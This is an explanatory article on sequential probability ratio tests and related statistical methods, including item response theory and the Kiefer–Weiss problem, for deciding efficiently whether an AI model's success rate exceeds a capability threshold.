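# Sequential tests for deciding whether an AI model exceeds a capability threshold

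## What does it mean to decide whether a model exceeds a threshold?

A sequential classification test is a procedure for deciding whether a test taker performs above or below a set level, using no more questions than needed. The tester asks one question at a time and, after each answer, either classifies the test taker as above or below the level or asks another question. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War for testing weapons and manufactured goods. Educational researchers later adopted it for pass/fail examinations, and since 2025 AI researchers have tried related methods on language models.

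Suppose a developer's release rule requires extra safeguards for any language model that can solve more than half of a certain class of tasks, such as finding security flaws in unfamiliar code. To apply the rule to a new model, the developer only has to know whether its success rate is above 50%. Rates of 71% and 74% lead to the same action, so there is no need to tell them apart.

Many safety evaluations take this form. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation results as informing decisions that require a clear-cut choice, such as whether to deploy a model. It advises evaluators to agree on the threshold while they design the test, to avoid arguments about it once the results are in. The right threshold depends on the harm. In the paper's worked example, a model reaches the threshold when its code spreads through a computer network and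 does damage 10% of the time. The 50% threshold used here is a round figure that keeps the arithmetic simple.

### Items, thresholds and errors

An item is one question or task that the tester gives to the model and scores, usually as right or wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring loses detail because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, a model that gets 90% of a procedure right but gets the last step wrong still scores zero. The item bank is the set of items a test draws from. The threshold, or cut score, is the level that separates "exceeds" from "does not exceed".

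A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false positive, with rate α, is a verdict of "exceeds" for a model that is below the threshold. A false negative, with rate β, is a verdict of "does not exceed" for a model that is above it. If the threshold marks a dangerous capability, a false negative lets a risky model through. A false positive leads to needless restrictions and, according to Gekker and colleagues, may make people less likely to trust the evaluation when a real danger appears. If the threshold is a minimum standard of competence, such as for a model that will sort medical letters, a false positive is the more serious error.

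The obvious test is to give the model a fixed number of items and see whether it gets more than half right. This works for a model far from the threshold, but for one close to it the verdict is hardly better than a coin toss. On 101 randomly drawn items, a model with a true success rate of 50.1% will get 50.6 right on average, which is 0.1 above the halfway mark of 50.5. Chance typically moves the count by about five items in either direction, fifty times that margin. The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict, calculated with the normal approximation to the binomial distribution.

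| True success rate | Wrong verdict, 101 items | Wrong verdict, 1,001 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 49% | 47% |
| 51% | 42% | 26% |
| 55% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 2% | practically 0 |

The figures are the same for models equally far below the threshold. Adding items narrows the range around the threshold where the result is close to chance, but no number of items eliminates it. To keep both error rates at 5%, a fixed-length test needs about 65 items to distinguish a model with a 40% success rate from one with a 60% success rate, and roughly 680,000 to distinguish 49.9% from 50.1%.

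Testers therefore choose two levels, p0 below the threshold and p1 above it, and accept either verdict for a model that lies between them. This band is called the indifference region. The following sections use an example in which the threshold is 50%, p0 is 40% and p1 is 60%. The error rate α is the chance of an "exceeds" verdict for a model at exactly 40%, and β is the chance of a "does not exceed" verdict for a model at exactly 60%. Models outside the band get wrong verdicts less often than models at its edges. Wald (1945) set up the problem this way in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, where the investigator chooses an acceptable risk of a wrong decision at each of two values of the quantity being tested.

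With α at 5%, a model whose true rate is 40% or lower would rarely get an "exceeds" verdict. The verdict is much weaker evidence that the true rate is above 50% than that it is above 40%. Even when the 65-item test works as designed, a model at 45% would get "exceeds" about one time in five.

### One set of questions, or the tasks it stands for

"More than half" can refer to a model's score on a particular set of questions, such as a published benchmark, or to its success rate over the larger population of tasks that the set represents.

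Kingsbury and Weiss (1980), in *A Comparison of Adaptive, Sequential, and Conventional Testing Strategies for Mastery Decisions*, explain Wald's method with a consignment of light bulbs. An inspector tests a small sample to decide whether the share of defective bulbs is low enough. The inspector could in principle remove all doubt about the consignment by testing every bulb in it, but a buyer who wants to know about the factory would still have some doubt, because the consignment is only a sample of the bulbs the factory makes.

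The same goes for a benchmark of 500 questions. Suppose a model gets 260 of them right, a score of 52%. The model has then answered more than half of those 500 questions correctly, though its score may vary between runs if it doesn't always answer a question the same way. A sequential test of the score on those 500 questions only avoids running the remaining ones. For the population of questions, 260 out of 500 fits any true rate from about 48% to 56% (a 95% interval), so even the full benchmark doesn't settle whether the true rate is above half. That interval also assumes the 500 questions are a random sample from the population, and people who write or collect questions by hand seldom have a list of the population to draw from.

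The developer's release rule concerns a class of tasks, so it needs the population rate, which is harder to estimate. Gekker and colleagues give the example of software vulnerabilities, where there are too many meaningfully different ones for a complete suite to be practical. Seemingly minor changes, such as the style of the code or added irrelevant text, can also shift a model's success rate. Gekker and colleagues leave open how an evaluator could verify that a suite holds enough similar challenges for failure on all of them to imply failure on the rest. A stopping rule cannot solve this problem, because its error rates apply to whatever population the items actually came from.

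### When items differ: item response theory

The arithmetic so far treats all items as interchangeable, which is reasonable for light bulbs. Test questions vary, and a right answer to a hard question is better evidence of ability than a right answer to an easy one. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that take account of this. Each test taker has an ability, written θ, and each item has properties of its own. Together they give the probability of a correct answer. In the one-parameter logistic model, the only property is the item's difficulty, b:

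P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Each step of ability above b raises the probability and each step below lowers it. The two-parameter logistic model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For an item with b = 0 and a = 1, plotting the probability of a correct answer against ability gives a stretched S-curve. The probability is 12% for a test taker with θ = −2, 27% for θ = −1, 50% for θ = 0, 73% for θ = 1 and 88% for θ = 2. Changing b slides the whole curve left or right without changing its shape. Doubling a to 2 makes the middle steeper, so the probabilities at θ = −1 and θ = 1 become 12% and 88%. This steeper item sharply separates test takers on either side of zero, but does little to distinguish θ = 2 from θ = 3, since both would almost always get it right.

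Kingsbury and Weiss use a three-parameter version, which adds a floor, c, for the chance of guessing the answer with no knowledge. It becomes the two-parameter curve when c = 0, and the one-parameter curve when all items also share the same a. Their formula multiplies a by 1.7, so their discrimination values are on a different scale from the ones above.

Under IRT the threshold is a value of θ, so a tester who starts from a success rate has to convert it. Kingsbury and Weiss average the curves of all the items in the bank, which gives the share of the bank that a test taker of any given ability would be expected to get right. The threshold is the ability at which this average curve crosses the chosen percentage. They built the four item banks in their study so that a pass mark of 60% fell at θ = 0.

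The indifference region also moves to the ability scale, with edges θ0 and θ1. Thompson (2007), in *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing*, notes that testers often set the edges a small constant below and above the threshold. In his example, the threshold is 0 and the constant is 0.3, and a test taker has a 52% chance of getting a certain item right at the lower edge and a 72% chance at the upper edge. Another item would give different percentages at the same two abilities. For the item with b = 0 and a = 1 above, the running example's 40% and 60% correspond to abilities of about −0.41 and 0.41.

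All this requires estimating a and b for every item from the answers of earlier test takers, up to 1,000 of them according to Thompson.

### Fixed-length, sequential and adaptive tests

In a fixed-length test, the tester chooses the number of items beforehand, and every test taker answers all of them. A school exam with a pass mark is a familiar example.

The length of a sequential test depends on the model's answers. A model that gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong is classified early, while a model near the threshold has to answer more items. Wald's rule, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), stops when the answers are sufficiently more probable at one edge of the indifference region than at the other. Kingsbury and Weiss call the procedure "not fully adaptive" because the items come at random or in a fixed order.

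In an adaptive test, the choice of items also depends on the answers. Test takers who have done well so far get harder items and those who have done badly get easier ones, so that each answer is as informative as possible about the person or model being tested. The length may vary too, or it may be fixed at, say, thirty items for everyone.

Some procedures fall between these descriptions. For example, a computer may pick the items that best separate test takers at the threshold. Thompson argues that this is not adaptive, because the choice uses only information about the items and not about the person answering. He also distinguishes stopping when the estimate is precise enough, as adaptive tests that measure ability often do, from stopping when the verdict is clear, as classification tests do.

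Kingsbury and Weiss compared the three designs on 500 simulated test takers. With a bank of identical items and a maximum of 50 per test, Wald's SPRT used 15.4 items on average and an adaptive procedure used 23.0, while the fixed-length test used all 50. However, the adaptive procedure's verdicts matched the test takers' true status more often than the SPRT's did. The SPRT's average length also depends on its settings, which here were an indifference region from 50% to 70% and a 10% allowance for each type of error.

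### From ordnance to examinations

Inspectors used a simpler form of the idea before the war. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig devised inspection schemes in 1929 that called for a second sample only if the first was equivocal. The general theory came out of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which worked for the American war effort. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) recounts its origin, drawing on the recollections of the group's director, W. Allen Wallis. Testing new ordnance took thousands of rounds, and an officer told Wallis that an experienced observer could often see much sooner that a design was far better or far worse than hoped. In 1943, Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman worked on a rule for stopping tests early, then handed the problem to Wald as the stronger mathematician.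 Wald at first expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones, but within two days he telephoned to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them. He wrote a report for the government that September and published the theory in June 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

In 1969, Richard Ferguson's doctoral dissertation at the University of Pittsburgh applied Wald's rule, which had been used on munitions, to a computer-assisted school test. Answers corresponded to the light bulbs in Wald's setting, and the items for one teaching objective corresponded to the consignment. Ferguson kept Wald's assumption that all items are alike, but according to Thompson, two chapters published in 1983 dropped it. Mark Reckase kept Wald's ratio but calculated the two probabilities separately for each item from its IRT curve. Kingsbury and Weiss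 put an interval around the test taker's estimated ability and stopped the test once the whole interval lay on one side of the threshold. They had tried an early version of this method in 1979 on items from military training tests.

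## How does the sequential probability ratio test reach a verdict?

Wald's test keeps a running total of evidence that rises with each right answer and falls with each wrong one. The test ends when the total reaches an upper or a lower boundary. In the simplest version, the tester draws right-or-wrong items at random from a large population, so a model with a true success rate of p has probability p of getting each item right, regardless of how it did on the others. If the items differ in known difficulty, each one needs its own calculation.

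### The running total

Suppose a model has answered r items correctly and w incorrectly. If its true success rate is p, the probability of that exact series of answers is p^r × (1 − p)^w. The tester calculates this probability for p1 and divides it by the probability for p0 to get the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 10, the answers are ten times as probable for a model at p1 as for a model at p0.

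The logarithm of the ratio is easier to work with, because each answer then adds a fixed amount to a sum (all logarithms here are natural):

- a right answer adds log(p1 / p0), which is positive
- a wrong answer adds log((1 − p1) / (1 − p0)), which is negative

This sum is the log-likelihood ratio. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* gives the procedure as a short program, which comes down to three steps:

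1. Set the upper boundary at log((1 − β)/α), the lower boundary at log(β/(1 − α)) and the sum at zero.
2. Draw an item, score the answer and add its amount to the sum.
3. If the sum is at or above the upper boundary, stop with the verdict "exceeds". If it is at or below the lower boundary, stop with "does not exceed". Otherwise go back to step 2.

In the running example, p0 is 40%, p1 is 60% and both error rates are 5%. A right answer adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, to the sum, and a wrong answer subtracts the same amount. The boundaries are log(0.95/0.05) and its negative, or ±2.94. Because right and wrong answers cancel, only the difference between their counts matters. A lead of seven right answers gives a sum of 2.84, just short of the boundary, and a lead of eight gives 3.24. The test therefore stops when right answers outnumber wrong ones by eight, or the reverse.

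Here is how one short test might go:

| Item | Answer | Lead of right over wrong | Sum | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | 0.41 | go on |
| 2 | right | 2 | 0.81 | go on |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 0.41 | go on |
| 4 | right | 2 | 0.81 | go on |
| 5 | right | 3 | 1.22 | go on |
| 6 | right | 4 | 1.62 | go on |
| 7 | right | 5 | 2.03 | go on |
| 8 | wrong | 4 | 1.62 | go on |
| 9 | right | 5 | 2.03 | go on |
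| 10 | right | 6 | 2.43 | go on |
| 11 | right | 7 | 2.84 | go on |
| 12 | right | 8 | 3.24 | stop: "exceeds" |

The model has answered ten items correctly and two incorrectly. These answers are 1.5^8, or about 25.6, times as probable for a model with 60% accuracy as for one with 40% accuracy.

Right and wrong answers have equal weight here only because 40% and 60% are equally far from 50%. In a test that distinguishes 10% from 20%, a right answer adds 0.693 and a wrong answer subtracts 0.118, so one right answer outweighs five wrong ones.

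### Where the boundaries come from

Let B be the likelihood ratio at which the test stops with "exceeds", and A the much smaller ratio at which it stops with "does not exceed". Now take every possible series of answers that ends in "exceeds". Each one is at least B times as probable at p1 as at p0, since the test would otherwise have gone on. The probabilities of all these series add up to 1 − β for a model at p1, because that is its chance of the correct verdict. For a model at p0 they add up to α. It follows that

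1 − β ≥ B × α

The same argument for the series that end in "does not exceed" gives

β ≤ A × (1 − α)

If the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, both lines would be equalities, with B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α). Wald's boundaries are the logarithms of these two values. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* and the MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) both derive them this way. The argument also requires that the test always ends eventually, which the lecture notes prove by showing that the chance of still being undecided after n items shrinks at least geometrically as n grows.

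According to TU Berlin, the boundaries depend only on the error rates that the tester will tolerate, not on p0 or p1. Those two success rates determine the size of the steps. If the tester narrows the band to 45% and 55%, the boundaries stay at ±2.94, but each answer moves the sum by only 0.20, so the test needs a lead of fifteen.

### Why the real error rate is below 5%

The sum in the running example moves in steps of 0.405, so it can never exactly equal the boundary of 2.94. It jumps from 2.84 to 3.24, overshooting the boundary by 0.30. The test therefore ends with a likelihood ratio of 25.6 when 19 would have been enough, and it makes fewer errors than the tester allowed for.

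The exact error rate follows from the inequalities above. A test that ends in "exceeds" always ends at a ratio of exactly 1.5^8, so the first inequality becomes an equality with B = 1.5^8. The example is symmetrical, so α and β are the same, and

α = β = 1 / (1 + 1.5^8) ≈ 3.75%

*The sequential probability ratio test* gives this result for any test in which the ratio goes up or down by the same factor at every step. The result also solves the gambler's ruin, an old problem in which two players bet one coin at a time until one has nothing left.

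A lead of seven would give an error rate of 5.5%, so the tester has to choose between 5.5% and 3.75%. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, had the same problem with 45% and 55%, where the closest available rates are 5.68% and 4.70%. They left Wald's test out of their comparison for that pair because it could not match the other tests' error rates.

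Overshoot usually makes both error rates smaller than their targets, but one rate can end up slightly above its target when the overshoot is larger at one boundary than at the other. With targets of 5%, the inequalities limit each rate to at most 1/19, or 5.3%, and their sum to at most 10%. To guarantee that neither rate exceeds its target, a tester can use log(1/α) and −log(1/β) as the boundaries. In the running example these are ±3.00, so a verdict still requires a lead of eight.

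### How many items the test uses

The expected test length comes from Wald's identity, which is that the average value of the sum when the test stops equals the average number of items times the average step per item.

To see why, consider the tenth item. Whether the tester asks it depends only on the first nine answers. If the tester asks it, its expected contribution to the sum is the average step, because the model's answer doesn't depend on what came before. Its overall expected contribution is therefore the average step times the probability that the test reaches item ten. The same is true of every other item. These probabilities add up to the average number of items asked, so the expected sum is the average step times that number.

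The tester can now solve for the length. Ignoring overshoot, the sum ends at the upper boundary with probability 1 − β for a model at p1, and at the lower boundary with probability β. So for a model at p1

average length ≈ [(1 − β) × log((1 − β)/α) + β × log(β/(1 − α))] / (average step at p1)

For a model at p0, the probabilities 1 − β and β in the formula become α and 1 − α, and the divisor becomes the average step at p0. In the running example, a model at 60% raises the sum by an average of 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081 per item, so the formula gives 33 items.

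The true average is 37 items, found by applying the identity to the lead itself, which has no overshoot. The lead ends at +8 with probability 96.25% and at −8 with probability 3.75%, an average of 7.4. For a model at 60% it grows by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per item, and 7.4 / 0.2 is 37. Overshoot therefore adds about four items. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes a general limit on overshoot, which the statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1970. Under his inequality, the average overshoot is at most the average squared step, with downward steps counted as zero, divided by the average step. For a model at 60%, overshoot can therefore add at most 15 items to the average.

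At a true rate of 50%, the average step is zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. The square of the lead gives the average test length instead. If the lead is d, the next answer makes it d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability, and the average of (d + 1)² and (d − 1)² is d² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by one per item on average. The test stops when the squared lead reaches 64, so it takes 64 items on average.

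These are the exact results for the rule of eight at several true rates:

| True success rate | Chance of "exceeds" | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.01% | 13 |
| 40% | 3.8% | 37 |
| 45% | 17% | 53 |
| 50% | 50% | 64 |
| 55% | 83% | 53 |
| 60% | 96.2% | 37 |
| 70% | 99.9% | 20 |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 13 |

A fixed-length test needs about 77 items to match the 3.75% error rates of the rule of eight. Wald's test saves about half of those items for a model at 40% or 60%, and over 80% of them for a model at 80%. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics also reports an average saving of 50% or more in many cases.

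Individual tests can be much longer or shorter than the average. For a model at 50%, the standard deviation is about 52 items, nearly as large as the average. About one test in a hundred takes more than 250 items. In practice, testers set a maximum length.

### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald suspected from the start that no equally accurate test could be shorter on average. He and Jacob Wolfowitz proved it three years after the test's publication, in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948). Suppose that an SPRT has an error rate of α for a model at exactly p0 and β for a model at exactly p1. Any other test, fixed or sequential, whose error rates at those two levels are no higher is at least as long on average as the SPRT, both for a model at p0 and for a model at p1.

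*The sequential probability ratio test* calls this result "unexpectedly strong". No test with the same or lower error rates can reach a verdict faster on average for models at 60%, even by taking longer over models at 40%.

The α and β in the theorem are the SPRT's actual error rates, which differ from the target rates when there is overshoot. In the running example, a tester could choose the required lead at random before the test, with a 70% chance of seven and a 30% chance of eight. This procedure has error rates of exactly 5% and averages 33 items for a model at 40% or 60%. The plain rule of eight averages 37 items but makes fewer errors. TU Berlin states the theorem in terms of the target rates, and that version holds only when there is no overshoot.

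The theorem also covers only two success rates. It doesn't apply to a model at 50%, or to one at 45% or 80%. For models outside the band this hardly matters in practice, because the test is short there anyway. Inside the band the SPRT is at its longest, and it can take more items on average than a fixed-length test with the same error rates. Whether it does so depends on how strict the error rates are:

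| Target for both error rates | Required lead | Average length at 40% or 60% | Average length at 50% | Fixed-length test with the same real error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 37 | 64 | about 77 |
| 1% | 12 | 59 | 144 | about 145 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 90 | 324 | about 251 |

With error rates of 5%, the SPRT is shorter on average than the fixed-length test whatever the model's true rate. For a model with a true rate of 50%, the two tests are equally long on average at 1% error rates, and the SPRT takes about 30% more items at 0.1%. This is because the SPRT's average length at a true rate of 50% is the square of the required lead. If stricter error rates double the lead, the average length quadruples at 50% but only roughly doubles at 40% and 60%. The length of the fixed test also grows roughly in proportion to the lead once the error rates are small.

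Novikov and colleagues found the same pattern when testing 40% against 50%. For models near the middle of that band, with error rates of 5%, Wald's test averages 213 items, compared with 268 for the fixed-length test. With error rates of 0.1%, it averages 1,173 items, compared with 944. The longest tests are a bigger problem, because at 0.1% one Wald test in a hundred takes more than 4,605 items, nearly five times the length of the fixed test.

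All this testing is for models on which the evaluator has agreed to accept either verdict. An evaluator who tests many models close to the threshold may therefore want a test that is much faster in the middle of the band, even if it is a little slower at the edges.

### The Kiefer–Weiss problem

A test's average length depends on the true success rate. In 1957, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test, among those with error rates α at p0 and β at p1, keeps the maximum average length over all true success rates as small as possible. This is called the Kiefer–Weiss problem.

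An easier, related problem is to choose one success rate between p0 and p1 and find the test that is shortest on average at that rate. If that test's average length is greatest at the chosen rate, it also solves the original problem, because any other test with the same error rates takes at least as long on average at that rate. Weiss showed in 1962 that the rate to choose is 50% for right-or-wrong items when p0 and p1 are equally far from one half and α equals β.

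Bartroff and Tartakovsky write that no one has found a strictly optimal test for the general problem. For right-or-wrong items, however, Novikov and colleagues can calculate one numerically, for both symmetrical and asymmetrical levels. They assign a penalty of one to each item and a larger penalty to each kind of wrong verdict, then work backwards from a maximum number of items. For every possible count of right answers, the program compares the expected penalty for stopping now with the expected penalty for asking another item and continuing optimally. It then adjusts the penalties for wrong verdicts until the error rates match the targets.

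For 45% against 55% with error rates of 5%, the resulting test averages 191 items in the worst case, while a fixed-length test takes 269. It never needs more than 733 items, whereas Wald's test has no maximum. Across the levels and error rates that Novikov and colleagues tried, the fixed-length test needed 1.3 to 1.55 times as many items as the optimal test's worst-case average. The advantage was smallest for the strictest error rates.

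### Lorden's 2-SPRT

The optimal test has curved boundaries that a computer must recalculate for each set of levels and error rates. Lorden (1976), in *2-SPRT'S and The Modified Kiefer-Weiss Problem of Minimizing an Expected Sample Size*, found a much simpler test that comes close to it. The tester picks a third success rate between p0 and p1 and runs two one-sided tests on the same answers.

In the running example, the third rate is 50%. The first test compares 50% with 40%. Each right answer adds log(0.5/0.4), or 0.223, to its sum, and each wrong answer subtracts log(0.6/0.5), or 0.182. When the sum reaches the test's boundary, the answers are no longer plausible for a model at 40%, and the verdict is "exceeds". The second test compares 50% with 60%, so wrong answers add 0.223 to its sum and right answers subtract 0.182. When this sum reaches its boundary, the verdict is "does not exceed".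 Neither test has a lower boundary, and the verdict comes from whichever test reaches its boundary first.

For a model that answers 50% of items correctly, Wald's sum moves up and down with no average drift toward either boundary. In the 2-SPRT, both sums rise by an average of 0.02 per item for such a model. They keep growing even if the numbers of right and wrong answers stay equal, so one of them must eventually reach its boundary.

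Boundaries at log(1/α) and log(1/β) keep the error rates at or below α and β. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that these boundaries are too cautious in symmetrical cases, where the true error rates are at most half of α and β. In the running example, the tester can therefore lower both boundaries from log 20 (3.00) to log 10 (2.30) and still keep the error rates below 5%.

The 2-SPRT also reduces to a counting rule, but the required lead shrinks as the test goes on. At first the test stops only at a lead of eleven. A lead of eight is enough from the 34th item, six from the 54th, four from the 74th and two from the 94th. The test ends by the 103rd item, when any lead is enough and one side must be ahead because 103 is odd. On a chart of the lead against the number of items, the region in which the test continues is a triangle that closes on the right, whereas for Wald's test it is a strip between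 two parallel lines.

By exact calculation, this 2-SPRT has error rates of about 4.5% and averages 50 items for a model at 50% and 37 for a model at 40% or 60%. The rule of eight averages 64 and 37, partly because its error rate is lower. For a fair comparison, the tester can again choose at random between a lead of seven and a lead of eight, this time in the proportion that gives an error rate of 4.5%. That version of Wald's test averages about 58 items at 50% and about 34 at 40% or 60%. The 2-SPRT therefore needs about eight fewer items in the middle of the band and about three more at its edges. It is also slower for very strong and very weak models, because it can't stop before the eleventh item, while the rule of eight can stop at the eighth. A developer who expects most models to be far from the threshold has little reason to prefer the 2-SPRT.

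Lorden proved that as the error rates shrink, the difference between the 2-SPRT's average length at the intermediate rate and the smallest possible average goes to zero. His computer calculations for normally distributed measurements showed efficiencies above 99% whatever the error rates. He wrote that the result applies directly to the Kiefer–Weiss problem for right-or-wrong items when the levels are symmetrical.

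When they are not symmetrical, the tester must first find the intermediate rate at which the test takes longest. Huffman (1983) proposed a way to choose it in *An Efficient Approximate Solution to the Kiefer-Weiss Problem*. In his calculations for exponentially distributed measurements, such as waiting times, the test's worst average length was within 2% of the smallest possible.

Kiefer and Weiss assumed that the true success rate is constant throughout the test. In *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026) dropped this assumption and looked for a test whose average length stays within a set limit for every possible series of answers. Their test tracks the likelihood ratio and a budget of remaining items. Once the budget is too small to have much chance of changing the verdict, the test randomly either stops at once or continues with a budget large enough to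 make a difference.

In one example from Fauss and colleagues, the two levels are one third and two thirds and the limit is 20 items. The sum of the two error rates is about 11% for the new test, compared with about 13% for a fixed test of 20 items. However, the new test's average length is the same for every series of answers, so a model that gets everything right takes 20 items on average, just like a model at the threshold. Some tests are also much longer than average. In 100,000 simulated runs, the median was 16 items and the longest was 2,150, though Fauss and colleagues warn that numerical problems make the exact figures for such long runs unreliable.

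## How does the test work when items differ in difficulty?

The rule of eight gives every right answer the same weight. It still works on a mixed bank as long as the tester draws items at random, because every draw then has the same overall chance of a right answer. It fails when the order isn't random. Suppose half of a bank is easy and half is hard, and a model gets 75% of the easy items right and 5% of the hard ones. Its success rate over the bank is 40%, so the correct verdict is "does not exceed". If the tester starts with the easy items, the model has eight more right answers than wrong ones after 16 items on average, and the verdict is "exceeds" more than 99.9% of the time.

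Even with random draws, the simple rule wastes evidence. Suppose another model, with a success rate of 60%, gets 95% of the easy items and 25% of the hard ones right. A wrong answer to an easy item is five times as probable for the 40% model as for the 60% model, while a right answer does little to distinguish them. A tester who knows these percentages can use them in the likelihood ratio instead of the overall 40% and 60%. A right answer to an easy item then adds log(0.95/0.75), or 0.24, and a wrong one subtracts log(0.25/0.05), or 1.61. For a hard item, a right answer adds 1.61 and a wrong one subtracts 0.24. By Wald's formula, which ignores overshoot, the average test for a model at 60% falls from 33 items to about 14.

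Thompson describes two ways to get the two percentages for each item. The versions of the test by Frick (1992) and Rudner (2002) take them from two groups of earlier test takers, such as licensed professionals and students. This works with small samples, but the tester needs some other way to tell the groups apart. Reckase's method, which Thompson says is the most common, takes both percentages from the item's IRT curve, at θ0 and θ1.

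### The weight of an answer

The calculation is simplest for an item whose difficulty equals the threshold. Put both at zero, and let the indifference region run from θ0 = −δ to θ1 = δ, so that δ is half its width. For an item with discrimination a, the two-parameter curve gives

P(correct at θ1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aδ)) = exp(aδ) / (1 + exp(aδ))

P(correct at θ0) = 1 / (1 + exp(aδ))

The upper probability is exp(aδ) times the lower one, so a right answer adds aδ to the sum. The curve is symmetric around the threshold, so a wrong answer subtracts the same amount.

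With δ = 0.3 and a discrimination of 1, each answer moves the sum by 0.3. The boundaries for 5% errors are still ±2.94, so a verdict requires a lead of ten. A model exactly at the threshold takes 10² = 100 items on average. With a discrimination of 2, each answer moves the sum by 0.6, so a lead of five is enough and the average at the threshold falls to 25 items. Both tests stop at a sum of exactly ±3, so they have the same error rate of 4.7%. For a model at either edge of the region, the averages are 61 items with a discrimination of 1 and 16 with a discrimination of 2. The rule of eight uses the same formula, with a = 1 and δ = 0.405.

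An item's discrimination value depends on the scale used to measure ability. *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing* (Eggen, 2008) describes a bank of 250 mathematics items for adult learners with an average discrimination of 3.09. This value is high partly because the learners' abilities had a standard deviation of only 0.52 on the scale used. With δ = 0.16, a typical item at the threshold moves the sum by 0.49, so six more right answers than wrong ones are enough to decide that a learner is above the threshold. In simulations with 5,000 test takers, 5% error rates and a maximum of 25 items, the tests used an average of 15.4 items and 95% of the verdicts were correct.

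When an item is harder or easier than the threshold, right and wrong answers no longer have equal weight. These are the amounts for δ = 0.3 and a threshold of zero:

| Discrimination | Difficulty | Right answer | Wrong answer | Chance of a right answer at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | +0.60 | −0.60 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | +0.53 | −0.07 | 12% |
| 1 | −2 | +0.07 | −0.53 | 88% |
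| 2 | 2 | +1.18 | −0.02 | 2% |

A right answer to an item two units too hard is strong evidence that a model exceeds the threshold, but a model at the threshold gives one only about once in eight tries. It usually answers wrong, which is almost no evidence, since a somewhat better model would probably have been wrong too. Classifying a model at the threshold therefore takes about 2.4 times as many of these items as it would with items at the threshold. When items are too easy, right answers are weak evidence, and a model would need 41 in a row to get "exceeds", compared with ten on items at the threshold.

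In every row, the gap between the two amounts is the discrimination times the full width of the region. Difficulty only determines how the gap is split. This gives a convenient way to keep score, which Eggen sets out for the two-parameter model:

sum = 2δ × (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …) − (k₁ + k₂ + …)

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k is the amount that a wrong answer to that item subtracts. The tester can work out every k before the test, so during the test they only need to add up the discriminations of the items the model got right and compare this weighted score with two limits. If all items have the same discrimination, as in the one-parameter model (also known as the Rasch model), the weighted score is in effect the number of right answers. Eggen (2011), in *Computerized classification testing with the Rasch model*, calls the procedure "elegant and simple" in that case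 and reports that it does much better than the best fixed-length tests.

### Multiple-choice items

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. With four options, the three-parameter curve has a floor of 25%. For an item at the threshold with a discrimination of 1, a wrong answer still subtracts 0.30, because the floor reduces the chance of a wrong answer by the same factor at both edges. A right answer now adds only 0.18, so a model needs 17 right answers in a row to get "exceeds". On the item two units too hard, the value of a right answer falls from 0.53 to 0.14, because a model that guesses still gets it right a quarter of the time.

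Guessing can also make a correct answer count more toward passing a high threshold than a low one. If a model gets this hard four-option item right, the answer adds 0.03 to the sum when the threshold is −2, 0.14 when it is 0 and 0.18 when it is 2. Without guessing, the order is reversed, and the answer adds 0.59, 0.53 and 0.30. *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test and Binary Item Response Models* describes this as a lack of monotonicity, and its abstract notes that several researchers have recommended choosing items at the threshold because of it.

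A tester who ignores guessing credits lucky answers to ability. According to Thompson, Reckase simulated answers from a three-parameter model and classified the test takers as if the one-parameter model were true. This lowered the threshold by 1.5 ability units. In later work, leaving out only the guessing floor while keeping each item's discrimination did much less damage.

### Choosing items for a decision

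A tester with a calibrated item bank can choose items instead of drawing them at random. The best items for the decision are those that separate models just below the threshold from models just above it, and testers can measure this separation in several ways.

Fisher information is the most common measure of how informative an item is. In the two-parameter model, it equals a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the chance that a model at the threshold answers correctly. An item with difficulty at the threshold has information of 0.25 if its discrimination is 1, and 1.00 if its discrimination is 2. If the items are two units harder, these values fall to 0.10 and 0.07. The item with higher discrimination is then less informative, because nearly every model around the threshold gets it wrong.

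Kullback–Leibler information uses the two edges of the region and is the average amount by which an answer moves the sum for a model at θ1. The weighted log-odds ratio is the average distance an answer moves the sum in either direction, across the whole population of test takers. Since the sum has to reach a boundary, both seem better suited to Wald's test than Fisher information, which does not use the edges.

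Lin and Spray (2000), in *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing*, tested whether the choice of measure matters. They simulated 100,000 test takers for each combination of settings, using 360 mathematics items from six forms of the ACT, an American college entrance exam. They found almost no difference between the measures at any width of the region, although they had expected the largest differences when it was wide. With a threshold of −0.32 and δ = 0.2, the tests averaged 64.7 items with either Fisher or Kullback–Leibler information and 65.7 with the log-odds ratio. With each measure, between 94.5% and 94.6% of the verdicts were correct.

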